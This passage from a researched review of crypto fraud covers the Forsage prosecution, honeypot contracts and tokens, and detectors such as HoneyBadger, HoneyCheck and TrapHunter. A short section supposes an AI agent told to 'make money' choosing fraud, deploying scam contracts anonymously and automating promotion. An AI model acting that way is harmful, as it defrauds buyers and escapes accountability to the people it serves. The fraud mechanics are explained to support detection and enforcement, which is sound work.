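Another three years passed before a founder appeared in a US court. Thailand extradited Oblamska in May 2026, and she pleaded not guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Thailand to Face Conspiracy Charges*. In June the court moved the trial from 14 July to 10 November 2026, according to the department's *United States v. Vladimir Okhotnikov et al*. BehindMLM's *Forsage scammer arrested in Thailand, extradited to US* places Sergeev and Maslakov in Russia and Okhotnikov in Dubai. A Georgian court sentenced Okhotnikov to ten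 years in his absence in March 2024, but he is beyond its reach in Dubai. The blog also describes a scheme called Meta Whale as the eighth relaunch of Forsage. By April 2026 Meta Whale's website had fewer than a thousand visits a month.

### What no order could reach

None of these actions affected the contract. Ethereum has no operator whom a court could order to delete a program. The founders probably couldn't have switched Forsage off either, even if they had been arrested and agreed to help. Apart from functions that only read data, the contract had just two, one to register new participants and one to sell existing participants another level. Authorities also had no pooled funds to freeze, since every payment went straight to other participants. The indictment includes a request to confiscate the proceeds, but only from defendants who are convicted.

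The website was much easier to act against. A US company hosted it, and most participants would have struggled without it. Almost 99% of them used accounts with no activity before Forsage existed, and the site taught them how to buy ether and set up a wallet. With the site offline, participants could still have called the contract directly, but few of these newcomers are likely to have known how. The founders' quarrel in March 2022 gives some idea of how much the scheme depended on its website and social media channels. CoinGeek reports that Okhotnikov lost access to the website and the Telegram channels but kept the YouTube channel, which had 41,500 subscribers, and used it to criticise a new scheme by two of the other founders.

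Exchanges that convert ordinary money into crypto could also help by refusing to deal with the addresses of known scams, as Kell and colleagues suggest. This works best against the few accounts at the top that want to cash out. It works less well against payments going in, because Forsage told newcomers to use their own wallets. Only 15% of the ether that reached participants' accounts came directly from known exchanges. An investigator at a large exchange also told the researchers that it would be unjust to hold a customer's funds without a request from law enforcement or a court.

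### If the deployer is an AI agent

Most of what authorities achieved against Forsage depended on knowing who was responsible. The founders made themselves easier to identify by giving interviews and appearing in promotional videos. Even then, the SEC had to sue Oblamska as "Jane Doe", also known as Lola Ferrari, and her real name appeared only in the indictment six months later. An AI agent can deploy a contract from an account that nobody registered, and it doesn't need to appear in a video. It can't go to prison or pay a fine, so authorities would have to find the person who set it up.

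| Measure | Must authorities know who is behind the contract? |
|---|---|
| Public warning | No, the contract's address or the website is enough |
| Order to stop, or civil judgment | Yes, someone has to receive the order and obey it |
| Arrest and trial | Yes, and a country has to hand the person over |
| Confiscating the proceeds | Usually, to show that the money comes from the crime |
| Blocking addresses at exchanges | No, but someone has to trace where the money went |
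| Taking down a website or videos | No, the hosting company or platform can act |

Payments can help investigators identify a person even when the contract itself doesn't. The first payment to the address that deployed Forsage came from the address that had deployed Million.money, an earlier scheme of the same type. An agent also needs funds to deploy a contract, and whoever supplied them may have left a similar trail. Identifying that person may not be enough to convict them, though. The Forsage indictment alleges that the defendants knowingly agreed to defraud investors. If someone merely told an agent to make money and the agent chose fraud, a prosecutor would find the same intent much harder to prove. Whether the agent's developer is liable and whether developers should build in a kill switch are separate questions.

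Promotion is also becoming easier to automate. A bot-detection tool classified about 47% of the tweets about Forsage as likely to come from bots, though such tools make mistakes. The SEC reached the US promoters fastest, and a scheme promoted by software may have no human promoters.

The first warning about Forsage came after five months, and a founder appeared in a US court only after more than six years. A token fraud of the kind that Cernera and colleagues studied may be over before anyone files a complaint.

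The rules for tokens also differ from those the SEC applied to Forsage. On 27 February 2025, staff of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance stated that typical meme coins, which people buy for entertainment or speculation around an internet joke or trend, are not securities. Their buyers therefore lack the protection of federal securities law. The staff excluded products labeled as meme coins to evade that law, and noted that other federal and state agencies can still pursue fraud. The wire fraud charge in the Forsage case, for instance, doesn't depend on whether the investment was a security. But the SEC, which was the first agency to sue Forsage's founders, would generally not be the one to act against an ordinary meme coin that turns out to be a rug pull.

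The European Union instead regulates the offer itself. Since 30 December 2024, its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has generally required anyone offering a token to the public to be a legal person, such as a company, and to publish a document describing the token. An AI agent acting on its own can't meet the first requirement. But regulators still need to find someone to hold responsible, and the regulation doesn't cover fully decentralised services that have no intermediary.

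## HoneyBadger: finding contracts that trap would-be thieves

Honeypot contracts leave far less time for a warning than Forsage did. In a 2019 study, Ferreira Torres and colleagues found that half of the honeypots that catch anyone do so within 16 hours of deployment. They built HoneyBadger, the first automatic detector for this fraud, which needs only a contract's bytecode.

Reading the source code gives little protection against a honeypot contract, because the published source is the bait. Ferreira Torres and colleagues collected 24 examples that people had described online and found eight techniques at three levels. One technique exploits the Ethereum virtual machine, the software that runs bytecode on the network's computers. Some of its rules, though public, differ from what a casual reader expects. Four techniques exploit the compiler, so the bytecode does something other than what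 the source appears to do. The other three exploit the block explorer Etherscan, which doesn't display everything about a contract, though many users trust what it does display.

Researchers have also mistaken honeypots for vulnerable contracts. *SmartBugs* is a collection of contracts for testing security tools. Its curated version lists 31 as open to reentrancy, an attack in which a caller withdraws money again before the contract has updated its records. According to *EF/CF* (2023), 19 of the 31 are honeypots. A security tool could therefore score well on this benchmark mostly by flagging contracts that nobody can rob.

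Some victims aren't trying to steal, though. Ferreira Torres and colleagues point out that some honeypots look like simple lotteries, and a person may pay in expecting a fair game.

### Running a program on unknowns

An ordinary test shows only how a program behaves on the particular inputs tested. Symbolic execution, which SADPonzi also uses, replaces each input with an unknown. Whenever the program reaches a check, the analysis follows both outcomes and records the condition for each. Each path through the program then has a list of conditions, and a tool called a solver works out whether any input values satisfy the whole list.

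Suppose a web shop's checkout program handles an order worth *x* euros. If *x* is below 50, the program adds postage, then checks whether *x* is above 80 and gives a discount if it is. Orders of 50 euros or more get free postage.

| Path | Conditions | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Free postage | *x* ≥ 50 | Yes, for example *x* = 60 |
| Postage, no discount | *x* < 50 and *x* ≤ 80 | Yes, for example *x* = 20 |
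| Postage and discount | *x* < 50 and *x* > 80 | No |

Someone skimming the program would see a discount for large orders, but no customer can ever get it. The solver proves this, whereas testing a thousand orders would only suggest it. In a smart contract, the unknowns include the caller, the amount sent and the contract's stored data.

The main difficulty is the number of paths. Ten independent yes-or-no checks in a row give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and loops add more. HoneyBadger therefore limits the repetitions of each loop and stops analyzing a contract after 30 minutes. These limits were rarely a problem because most Ethereum contracts are short. The average contract had 179 paths, the median analysis took 31 seconds, and 98% of analyses finished in time. On average, the analysis covered about 91% of a contract's code.

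### Payments that cannot happen

Most tools of this kind discard impossible paths to save time, since code that never runs can't do any damage. HoneyBadger keeps them. If a contract has code that pays its entire balance to the caller, but that code lies on an impossible path, the contract appears to offer money that it can't pay. An honest programmer could write such code by mistake, as in the web shop, but the mistake would be odd in a contract that holds ether and invites strangers to send more.

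HoneyBadger first executes a contract's bytecode symbolically and records every payment and its conditions. It then discards contracts that can't both receive and send ether, because a honeypot has to do both. Finally, it applies eight rules, one for each honeypot technique. Some rules concern impossible execution paths, while others concern a payment's amount, its recipient or the stored data it depends on.

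HoneyBadger's rules describe behaviour, so it can detect the same technique in programs that look very different. Ferreira Torres and colleagues compared honeypots by normalised Levenshtein distance, as Bartoletti's team did with Ponzi contracts, and found pairs that shared a technique although their bytecode was only 11% similar. A search for near-copies of known honeypots would have missed many of them.

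One drawback of working from bytecode is that the compiler discards some of the information in the source code. A few rules therefore have to rely on indirect signs, which sometimes also appear in contracts that aren't honeypots.

### What the scan found

Ferreira Torres and colleagues gathered 2,019,434 contracts deployed between August 2015 and October 2018. Most were exact copies of others, which left 151,935 different programs to analyse. HoneyBadger flagged 460 of these, or 690 contracts counting the copies.

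To check the results, the team read the source code of the 323 flagged programs whose source was available on Etherscan. They confirmed 282 as honeypots, a precision of 87%. All 41 false alarms came from three of the eight rules, and the least precise rule was right 82% of the time.

The paper calls the remaining 18% a false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of innocent programs that get flagged, which was much lower. If HoneyBadger was wrong equally often about the flagged programs without source code, it raised about 58 false alarms on roughly 151,500 innocent programs, a rate of 0.04%. At the 1.5% rate implied by Huynh and colleagues' Ponzi detector, there would have been about 2,300 false alarms for some 400 honeypots. Narrow rules keep false alarms low enough for a detector to be usable when fraud is this rare.

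The team then went through the transactions of the 282 confirmed honeypots and counted an address as a victim if it had put in more ether than it got back and didn't appear to belong to the creator. They found 240 victims. The creators made a total profit of 257 ether, worth $90,118 when they withdrew it. These figures are lower bounds, because the team left out the copies and every honeypot it couldn't confirm.

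Even so, the honeypots operated on a small scale. Only about 37% of them caught anyone, and most of those caught a single victim, although one caught 97. One address lost money to four different honeypots. The total profit was about a fifth of what the 191 early Ponzi schemes took in.

Other users tried to warn people in comments on Etherscan. Of the 282 honeypots, 87 had comments, most of them saying that the contract might be a honeypot. Sixteen of these 87 caught someone before the first comment, and only four did afterwards. Ferreira Torres and colleagues conclude that users check the comments before sending money. But more than half of the honeypots that caught anyone caught their first victim within a day, so many of those with comments may already have been too old to attract attention when the comments appeared.

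### Eight rules and no more

HoneyBadger can only detect techniques for which someone has written a rule. Its designers acknowledge this and made new rules easy to add, but someone must first find an example of a new technique and understand it. By then, people may already have lost money to it. SADPonzi has the same limitation with new payout structures.

HoneyBadger is also dated. Its symbolic execution engine comes from an older program called Oyente. In *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode*, di Angelo, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) ran Oyente and 11 other tools on a sample representing all 48 million contracts deployed on Ethereum up to January 2022. Oyente can't process an instruction that Ethereum introduced after HoneyBadger's data ended and that almost every new contract came to contain. A tool usually can't follow an execution path past an instruction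 it doesn't recognize. Di Angelo and colleagues didn't test HoneyBadger, but without an update to its engine, it would probably miss even familiar techniques in recent contracts.

### Recognising the trail of payments

Camino, Torres and colleagues (2019), a team that included all three HoneyBadger authors, followed up the same year with *A Data Science Approach for Detecting Honeypots in Ethereum*, which trained a model mainly on how money moves in and out of a contract. Whatever the trick in the code, a honeypot's creator has to put in bait, wait for someone to pay and take everything out, so a honeypot that uses a new trick might still show a familiar pattern of payments.

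For each transaction, the team recorded who had sent it, whether it failed, and whose balance rose or fell. The model used how often each of the 244 possible combinations occurred in a contract's history. It also used transaction statistics, such as average value, and features of the source code, such as its length and compiler version. The training data consisted of 295 confirmed honeypots from the HoneyBadger study, including copies, and 158,568 other contracts with published source.

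The model was a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Camino and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen honeypot above a randomly chosen other contract. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With all the information, the model reached 0.968 on contracts it had not seen in training. The most informative feature by far was how often the creator paid ether into the contract, which is consistent with a honeypot needing ether as bait.

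More surprisingly, the facts about the source code alone gave 0.942, even though a contract's length and compiler version don't show whether it contains a trap. Part of the explanation is that honeypots must be short enough for a victim to read. The rest may reflect when they were written. All but one of the honeypots used the same series of compiler versions, and Camino and colleagues warn that such patterns could become irrelevant as compilers change.

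### Removing one technique at a time

In that first test, the training data included other examples of every technique. Camino and colleagues then tested the model on techniques missing from its training data. For each of the eight techniques, they removed all honeypots that used it, trained the model on the rest of the data, and counted how many of the removed honeypots the model detected.

| Level of the removed technique | Honeypots removed | Recognised | Recall |
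|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Compiler | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Compiler | 39 | 37 | 95% |
| Compiler | 43 | 39 | 91% |
| Compiler | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Block explorer | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Block explorer | 135 | 123 | 91% |
| Block explorer | 31 | 28 | 90% |

Altogether the model recognised 269 of the 295, or 91%. HoneyBadger without the relevant rule would be expected to find almost none of them. This was an early direct test of novelty in fraudulent contracts. Unlike in a test on a random split, the trick itself was new to the model. (Later researchers have tested novelty in other ways, for instance by date.)

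The test doesn't measure false alarms, because each test set contained only honeypots. A model that flagged every contract would have scored 100% in all eight rows. With 158,568 other contracts in the data, each percentage point of false positives would mean almost 1,600 false alarms. Some of the groups are also tiny, and a detector that catches half of such honeypots would still find four out of four once in 16 tries.

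A second experiment gives some idea of the false alarms. Camino and colleagues used the model to rank the contracts without a honeypot label from most to least suspicious, then read the top 100. They found that 57 were honeypots. Fifty of those used known techniques, so HoneyBadger had missed them even though it had the right rules. It had found 282 honeypots and missed at least these 50, so its recall on contracts with published source can't have been much above 85%. The other seven used two techniques that weren't among the original eight. These seven are stronger evidence than the table, because the researchers didn't know about those two techniques when they built the model.

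But the techniques in both experiments were new only in a limited sense. All the honeypots came from the first few years of Ethereum, and humans wrote them for the same kind of victim. The HoneyBadger study also found 53 creators with at least two honeypots each, 11 of whom had used different techniques. Removing a technique from the training data therefore didn't always remove its creator's other contracts, and the model could have learned that creator's habits from them. The results show that the model can recognise an unfamiliar trick within a familiar scheme, but not how it would do on a scheme that moves money differently, or on contracts by an AI agent that has none of those creators' habits.

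They also don't show how early an alarm would come. Camino and colleagues used each contract's full history up to the end of their data, which could include the creator's final withdrawal. An alarm before the first victim seems possible in principle, since 192 of the 295 honeypots never received a deposit from anyone but their creator and the model still recognised most honeypots. But nobody measured how well the model recognises honeypots when the bait is the only payment so far.

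### Later attempts

Other researchers soon found more techniques. *An Ever-evolving Game* (2020) used transaction logs to study real attacks on Ethereum. It uncovered previously unknown honeypots and another new technique, according to *The Greed Trap* (Norouzi, 2023).

Norouzi's master's thesis, written in Montreal, is the closest to a replication of HoneyBadger. Its tool, HoneyVader, also uses symbolic execution, but it starts from who can be paid instead of from a list of tricks. It looks for contracts that accept money from anyone, pay only their owner and never allow the owner to change. Many of these are honest, such as a message board that charges for each post and lets its owner collect the fees. HoneyVader therefore flags a contract only if its code also seems to let someone else get the money or become the owner but never actually does.

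Norouzi ran HoneyVader on 375,962 different programs. It found 4,399 that could pay only their owner and flagged 139 as honeypots. Of the 65 flagged programs with available source code, 59 were real honeypots. In HoneyBadger's original set of 151,935 programs, HoneyVader found seven honeypots that HoneyBadger had missed, two of which used a new technique. So a rule about payments can detect an unfamiliar technique without training data.

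But HoneyVader covers only traps that are complete at deployment, which excludes two of the original eight techniques. Those two account for 164 of the 282 confirmed honeypots. HoneyVader also found none of the known examples of two other techniques, because of limitations in the symbolic execution engine that Norouzi took from HoneyBadger. Norouzi later thought a different engine might have been better.

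The thesis also disputes 13 of the contracts that Ferreira Torres and colleagues had confirmed by hand as honeypots. Norouzi examined them and concluded that they weren't honeypots; users had withdrawn money from five of them. If Norouzi is right about all 13, HoneyBadger's precision falls from 87% to 83%, which is still high. But other studies have reused the same labels, so any mistakes carry over to their models. The survey *AI-powered Fraud Detection in Decentralized Finance* (2023) describes a later model trained on opcode sequences from HoneyBadger's honeypots, and Camino and colleagues' 295 honeypots came from the same list.

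The survey found that research on detecting honeypot contracts remained limited. Norouzi had noticed a different trap, in which ordinary buyers rather than would-be thieves bought tokens they couldn't sell, and knew of no prominent tool for detecting it.

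## Tokens that can be bought but not sold

The trap for ordinary buyers that Norouzi noticed had already made headlines. In October 2021, someone launched an unofficial token named after the Netflix series *Squid Game* and promised buyers an online game with prize money. The token cost about one cent on the Tuesday and more than $11 by Friday afternoon. By then, as Morris reported in *‘Squid Game’ crypto is up more than 86,000% in a week* (2021), the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap was warning that multiple users had been unable to sell, but the price kept rising.

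Blocking sales helped cause the rise. In a liquidity pool, every purchase pushes a token's price up and every sale pushes it down. If only the creators can sell, and they wait, the price only rises, which attracts more buyers. The following Monday, the developers sold 70 million tokens and the price fell from $2,856 to less than a tenth of a cent, according to The Block's *Unofficial Squid Game token crashes 99% as devs dump for $12 million*. The project's website and social media accounts disappeared the same day, as Bateman reported in *Squid Game cryptocurrency loses all value in minutes* (2021). The Block reported that the developers took $11.9 million, but Wu and colleagues put the losses at more than $3.3 million.

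CoinMarketCap learned from buyers that the token could not be sold. A simulated sale can reveal this without a victim, and Cernera and colleagues simulated sales to examine the tokens that Telegram groups promote.

### Pump groups that trap their own members

In a pump-and-dump, a group buys a cheap asset together to drive up its price, then sells to outsiders who mistake the rise for real demand. The organisers often announce the asset at an agreed time in public channels on the messaging app Telegram. Cernera and colleagues found 83 channels used to organise such events on exchanges with liquidity pools. Two researchers read each channel's messages from its creation to January 2025, which yielded 3,677 events to analyse. Nearly all of them took place on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Binance launched in 2020. It runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum but charges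 lower fees.

During the events, 159,831 addresses bought a promoted token but only 73,693 sold one. The team tested the tokens with its own tool, HoneyCheck, and found that 2,629 of the events (71.5%) had targeted honeypot tokens. The subscribers expected to profit from outsiders, but the organisers were taking the subscribers' money. Honeypot contracts trap would-be thieves in a similar way, but the subscribers could be caught without reading any code.

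Honeypots largely replaced genuine pump-and-dumps during the period studied. Of the events in which HoneyCheck found no honeypot, 94.5% took place before June 2022. The tokens also became shorter-lived. Most honeypot tokens were less than two days old when the event began, and half saw their last trading activity within about a day. For tokens in the other events, the median time to last trading activity was 211 days.

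The 71.5% applies only to these channels, which the researchers found by searching for words such as "pump" and following links between channels. It doesn't show how common honeypots are among tokens in general.

### One afternoon in October 2022

On 11 October 2022, at 14:00 UTC, a channel called CRYPTO PUMP GROUP ALEX WALKER told its subscribers to buy a token named VAULT. The token's contract was about four hours old. Anyone who looked it up before buying would have seen 30 recent trades, including both purchases and sales, but the token's creator had made them all.

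Buyers at 33 addresses responded immediately. They spent between a few dollars and nearly $300 each, about $1,589 in total, and received no tokens. Then the price shot up, as the channel had promised. Accounts working with the creator had started making large purchases at 14:05. At 14:21 they sold everything and the price collapsed. To a subscriber watching the chart, this would have looked like an ordinary pump-and-dump in which others had acted faster.

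At 14:47 the channel's administrator posted a chart advertising a 2,000% rise. The administrator also deleted the token's address from the announcement, supposedly to keep latecomers from buying. This made it harder for subscribers to check what had happened. Shortly before 18:00, the creator emptied the pool.

The money funded more events of the same kind. Cernera and colleagues traced it through a chain of 27 addresses that created new tokens, which two Telegram channels took turns promoting. The organiser made $80,069 in 45 days. The average VAULT buyer lost about $48, hardly enough to justify a police complaint or a lawsuit.

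### Who made money

The study compares the results of the honeypot events with those of the remaining 1,048, which it treats as genuine pump-and-dumps. Nobody can tell from the blockchain who organised a genuine pump-and-dump, so the comparison uses everyone who bought in the week before the event and sold during it.

| | Honeypot events | Genuine pump-and-dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers (or early buyers) who gained | 99.3% | 60.4% |
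| Their average gain | $2,721 | $481 |
| Other buyers who lost money | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Their average loss | $111 | $138 |
| Average gain of the other buyers who gained | $13 | $351 |

The organisers of the honeypot events made more than $7.1 million in total. Everyone else had almost the same chance of losing money in both kinds of event, although a quick buyer in a genuine pump-and-dump could at least make a worthwhile profit. The honeypot mainly reduced the organisers' risk, because other people couldn't sell first and ruin the price, as they can in a genuine pump-and-dump. The 18 honeypot organisers who failed to make a profit lost an average of $10, mostly in transaction fees.

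The organisers' own accounts made up 10.6% of the addresses in the honeypot events but accounted for about 72.5% of the money spent on purchases and 92.6% of the money from sales. So a buyer who sees others selling a token can't conclude that everyone can sell it.

### How HoneyCheck works

A simulated sale puts no money at risk, and nobody else sees it. HoneyCheck runs one in six steps and compares the result with what an ordinary token would have returned:

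1. Copy the state of the blockchain at a chosen moment, meaning all its contracts, balances and settings, and give a new account some money.
2. Calculate from the pool's reserves how many tokens a small purchase should bring.
3. Make the purchase and count the tokens that arrive.
4. Give the exchange permission to move those tokens, which every sale requires.
5. Wait for a set time, if desired, since some tokens don't block sales immediately.
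6. Calculate what a sale should bring, try to sell all the tokens, and count the money that arrives.

The tool expresses any shortfall in the purchase as a fee:

fee = (expected amount − received amount) / expected amount.

The same formula is used for the sale. In the earlier example of a pool with 10 ether and 1,000 tokens, spending 0.01 ether on a test purchase should return 0.999 tokens, ignoring the exchange's own fee. If 0.949 tokens arrive, the token's fee is about 5%, which some legitimate tokens also charge. If only 0.01 arrive, the fee is 99% and the buyer has lost nearly everything, even though the transaction went through.

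HoneyCheck classifies a token as a honeypot if the permission or the sale fails, or if either fee exceeds 90%. The 90% threshold separates two groups in the data, one with moderate or no fees and the other with fees close to 100%. Many honest tokens block very large trades to stop a single buyer from dominating the market, so a large test purchase could cause a false alarm. The researchers therefore used 0.1% of the pool's reserves or $10, whichever was more.

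For each Telegram event, the researchers copied the blockchain as it stood just after the announcement. Of the 2,121 promoted tokens, 1,286 failed at the permission or sale step and another 206 charged more than 90%, making 1,492 honeypots in total. The researchers found 191 of these by waiting before the sale.

HoneyCheck needs neither source code nor a description of the trick. In 112 cases, the token failed when the test account tried to give the exchange permission. None of these tokens had published source code, so Cernera and colleagues could only guess how the block worked, but the test still detected it. HoneyBadger, by contrast, needs a rule for every technique. A tool that tests only the effect should handle unfamiliar code better, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, as long as the effect is present during the test.

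### Checking HoneyCheck against known tokens

The team validated HoneyCheck on 1,859 tokens that Huynh, Dau and colleagues (2023) had already labelled for *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams*, a study of honeypot tokens by some of the researchers behind the time-series Ponzi detector. They had selected tokens with at least ten buyers and no more than one seller, then read each token's source code and checked its creator's transactions. HoneyCheck flagged 1,676 of the 1,859, or 90.2%.

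The team used 967 tokens from the official list of PancakeSwap, the exchange where the Squid Game token traded, as examples of honest tokens, and HoneyCheck flagged none of them. But PancakeSwap's staff review the tokens on this list, so these tokens are not typical of those a buyer finds in a Telegram channel. Huynh and colleagues had already criticised the use of popular tokens as examples of honest ones, because a detector may learn to separate popular tokens from unpopular ones. HoneyCheck doesn't learn from examples, so it can't make that exact mistake. Still, nobody has measured how often HoneyCheck flags honest tokens in their first hours, when the creator may have paused trading for a legitimate reason such as an unfinished presale.

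The comparison with two commercial services needs some care. Honeypot.is also simulates trades, while GoPlus mainly analyses a token's code.

| | Promoted tokens flagged (of 2,121) | Labelled honeypots flagged (of 1,859) |
|---|---|---|
| HoneyCheck | 1,492 | 1,676 (90.2%) |
| Honeypot.is | 856 | 1,620 (87.1%) |
| GoPlus | 138 | 1,107 (59.6%) |

HoneyCheck appears to be far ahead on the promoted tokens, but it tested each token as it was during the event, whereas the commercial services can only test a token as it is today. Many of the pools are now empty, so those services have nothing to trade against. Of the 636 tokens that HoneyCheck flagged and Honeypot.is did not, Honeypot.is had classified 388 as "unknown". The comparison shows that HoneyCheck is better for investigating old frauds, but it is weak evidence of which service would have given a better warning on the day. On the labelled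 honeypots, the two simulators were only three percentage points apart.

When honeypots are common, they can make up a large share of the tokens that pass a test, even if the test catches 90% of them. Suppose 70 of 100 new tokens are honeypots, roughly the share in the Telegram events, and a tool catches 90% of them with no false alarms. It flags 63 tokens and passes 37. Seven of those 37, almost one in five, are honeypots. Nearly all of a honeypot detector's alarms would be right at this rate, but its passes would be much less reliable than a Ponzi detector's. Ponzi contracts are so rare that most of a Ponzi detector's alarms would be wrong.

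### A pass applies only to the moment tested

A simulated sale shows whether a particular account could have sold a particular amount in a particular state of the blockchain. It does not show whether a buyer will be able to sell next week, because the token's owner may first use a power that the contract gives them, such as raising a fee, pausing trading or blocking an address.

Cernera and colleagues examined a sample of the 183 labelled honeypots that HoneyCheck missed and found two main causes. Some contracts contained a restriction that nobody had activated. In others, the owner blocked buyers only after they had bought, so a test that buys and sells once at a single moment can't detect the block. The researchers argue that blocking buyers afterwards takes more work and is harder to do on a large scale. They don't regard every miss of the first kind as an error, because honest projects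 also include restrictions they may never use.

*A Sea of Coins* (Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo, 2025) suggests that a token's status often changes early. It followed 17,194 tokens that appeared on the exchange Uniswap V2 between October and December 2024. Honeypot.is or GoPlus flagged about 88% of them at some point, and most of those became honeypots within their first few trades. A buyer who tested a token before those trades could have received a correct result that was out of date minutes later. The 88% figure probably overstates fraud, because a flag from either service was enough and the two use different criteria.

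Repeating the test helps. *Why Trick Me* (Gan, Wang and Lin, 2023) presents an earlier detector that watches a pool block by block and simulates sales from real buyers' accounts. It also looks for tokens that disappear from those accounts without the buyers' consent. The detector flagged 8,443 of 10,000 randomly chosen Uniswap pools as abnormal. But it can't detect a restriction that the owner hasn't switched on yet. It can detect the blocking of individual buyers only after at least one has been blocked, so it helps later buyers more than the first.

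Gan and colleagues also acknowledge that their tool can't distinguish a fraudulent blocklist from a legitimate one, such as USDC's. USDC is a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. Someone has to check such cases by hand.

### Powers that honest tokens share

Some widely used tokens also have blocklists. The most used contract on Ethereum in 2023 was USDT, another dollar token, from the company Tether. In *Understanding End-User Perception of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts*, Panicker, Soremekun and colleagues (2024) found that its owner can block users, pause all transfers, charge fees on them and replace the contract's rules. All of these are intended features. The researchers then examined the next 78 most used token contracts and found the most common such power in 19.2% of them.

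In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million in USDT in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). For the wallets' owners, the immediate effect was the same as that of a honeypot token, because they still held the tokens but couldn't move them.

Creators of popular tokens can have such powers too. Huynh and colleagues found that Lido's token, then one of the 60 largest crypto assets, had a switch for suspending transfers. They saw no sign of bad intent, but noted that the creator could still use the switch to trap buyers.

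A detector that flagged every contract with a blocklist, a pause switch or an adjustable fee would therefore flag some of the most widely used tokens. The code shows what an owner can do, but whether the owner will do it fraudulently depends on facts outside the code, such as whether the owner is a known company that customers can sue. Publishing a token's rules doesn't settle whether it is fraudulent, because few buyers understand them. When Panicker and colleagues surveyed 110 people familiar with crypto, most did not understand some of the real risks of transferring USDT and confused them with invented ones. Those who rated themselves as good programmers did no better.

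### TrapHunter: asking what a power is for

Wu and colleagues try to separate legitimate powers from traps. Their detector, TrapHunter, compares a token's source code with a standard version from OpenZeppelin, a widely audited library of contracts. It reduces every function to a list of basic actions, so that differences in naming and style don't affect the comparison. It also records when one function depends on a stored value that another function can change. This record is essential because a transfer function that subtracts a fee looks harmless on its own, even when a separate function lets the owner set the fee to any level.

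Wherever the token departs from the standard version, TrapHunter gives a language model a description of that path through the program, but not the original source code. The model checks the departure against six kinds of trap and outputs a verdict and a reason for each. TrapHunter runs the model three times, with settings that make its output more or less varied, and takes the majority verdict.

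In its last stage, TrapHunter tests the suspected trap on a copy of the blockchain. To check whether a function blocks sales, it makes a transfer, calls the function, and repeats the transfer. If the first transfer succeeds and the second fails, it reports a confirmed trap.

The test confirms less than its name suggests. It proves that the power exists and works, which rules out cases where the language model has misread the program. It can't show that the power has no legitimate purpose, because Tether could produce the same result by freezing an account between two transfers. That judgement still depends on the model alone.

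The team tested TrapHunter on 269 malicious contracts. Many contained several kinds of trap, so there were 501 labelled traps. The scores below are averages over three language models: DeepSeek-v3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Kind of trap | Labelled traps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking transfers or sales | 224 | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| Creating unlimited new tokens | 111 | 92.3% | 84.4% |
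| Manipulating fees | 71 | 94.7% | 75.6% |
| Changing users' balances | 59 | 28.2% | 79.6% |
| Destroying users' tokens | 20 | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| Recording false transfers | 16 | 51.9% | 83.3% |
| All | 501 | 81.8% | 85.4% |

TrapHunter does best on the trap that defines a honeypot token. Two older tools, Pied-Piper and CRPWarner, found only 36% and 49% of these traps. TrapHunter is least precise at detecting changed balances, where more than 70% of its alarms were false. Some honest tokens regularly adjust every holder's balance by design, and the language models often misclassified this as theft. It is evidently hard to judge a token's purpose when honest and fraudulent versions perform the same actions.

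The full system with GPT-5 had 83% precision and 87% recall. When the team replaced the language model with software that tried more than five million transactions on each contract, precision rose to 99%, but recall fell to about 50%. The model finds many traps that trial and error misses, but it also introduces most of the false alarms.

With GPT-5, TrapHunter detected 436 of the 501 labelled traps and confirmed 373 of them by execution. The paper calls the other 63 false alarms by the model, yet counts them as correct detections in its 87% recall figure. Either the labels for those 63 are wrong, or the execution test rejected real traps and recall after confirmation is only about 74%.

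A smaller test gives a rough idea of how often TrapHunter flags innocent tokens. The team collected 48 recent Ethereum contracts with published source code and classified them by hand. TrapHunter caught all 25 that contained a trap, but it also flagged 6 of the 23 others, a false-positive rate of 26%. With so few contracts, the true rate could be much lower or higher. But even a 10% rate would be a serious problem for a service that blocked developers based on TrapHunter's results, because it would block honest ones too.

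### Testing the effect or judging the purpose

| | HoneyCheck | TrapHunter |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whether a purchase and sale succeed | Whether unusual code has a legitimate purpose |
| What it needs | A token with money in its pool | The token's source code |
| Time per token | Seconds | About 2.5 to 15 minutes |
| Known frauds found | 90.2% of 1,859 tokens | 85.4% of 501 traps |
| Innocent contracts flagged | 0 of 967 established tokens | 6 of 23 recent contracts |

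The scores in the last two rows come from different collections, so they don't show which tool is more accurate. HoneyCheck passes a token whose owner has the power to block sales but hasn't used it yet, whereas TrapHunter is designed to find such powers. TrapHunter needs a token's source code, so it can't examine about a third of the tokens that the Telegram channels promoted, but HoneyCheck can test those.

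HoneyCheck has the advantage of speed if the buyer waits for an announcement. The 33 VAULT buyers had all paid within about five minutes, while TrapHunter takes roughly 15 minutes with GPT-5 or Gemini. TrapHunter could have finished in time if someone had started it when the contract appeared that morning, provided the source was already available. It could also work before deployment, when there is no pool to trade in yet.

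Huynh and colleagues had already combined the two approaches in a tool called TrapdoorAnalyser. It labels a token as a trap only if a simulated sale fails and the error leads back to a suspicious element in the source code, and as safe only if the trades succeed and the code contains no such element. The tool identified 11,943 traps and 18,548 safe tokens on Uniswap V2, but about 70,000 other tokens with published source code received neither label. Requiring the two checks to agree makes the labels more reliable, but a buyer would often get no answer.

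A token that passes both checks can still become worthless if its creator withdraws the pool's reserves, because buyers who are allowed to sell may then have no one to sell to.

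## Rug pulls: combining contract code with trading data

A rug pull doesn't require malicious code. Suppose a creator opens a pool with 10 ETH and 1,000,000 new tokens, and the pricing rule keeps the product of the two reserves at 10,000,000 (ignoring fees). Buyers then pay in 20 ETH, which brings the pool to 30 ETH. The pool now holds 10,000,000 / 30, or about 333,333 tokens, and the buyers have received the other 666,667.

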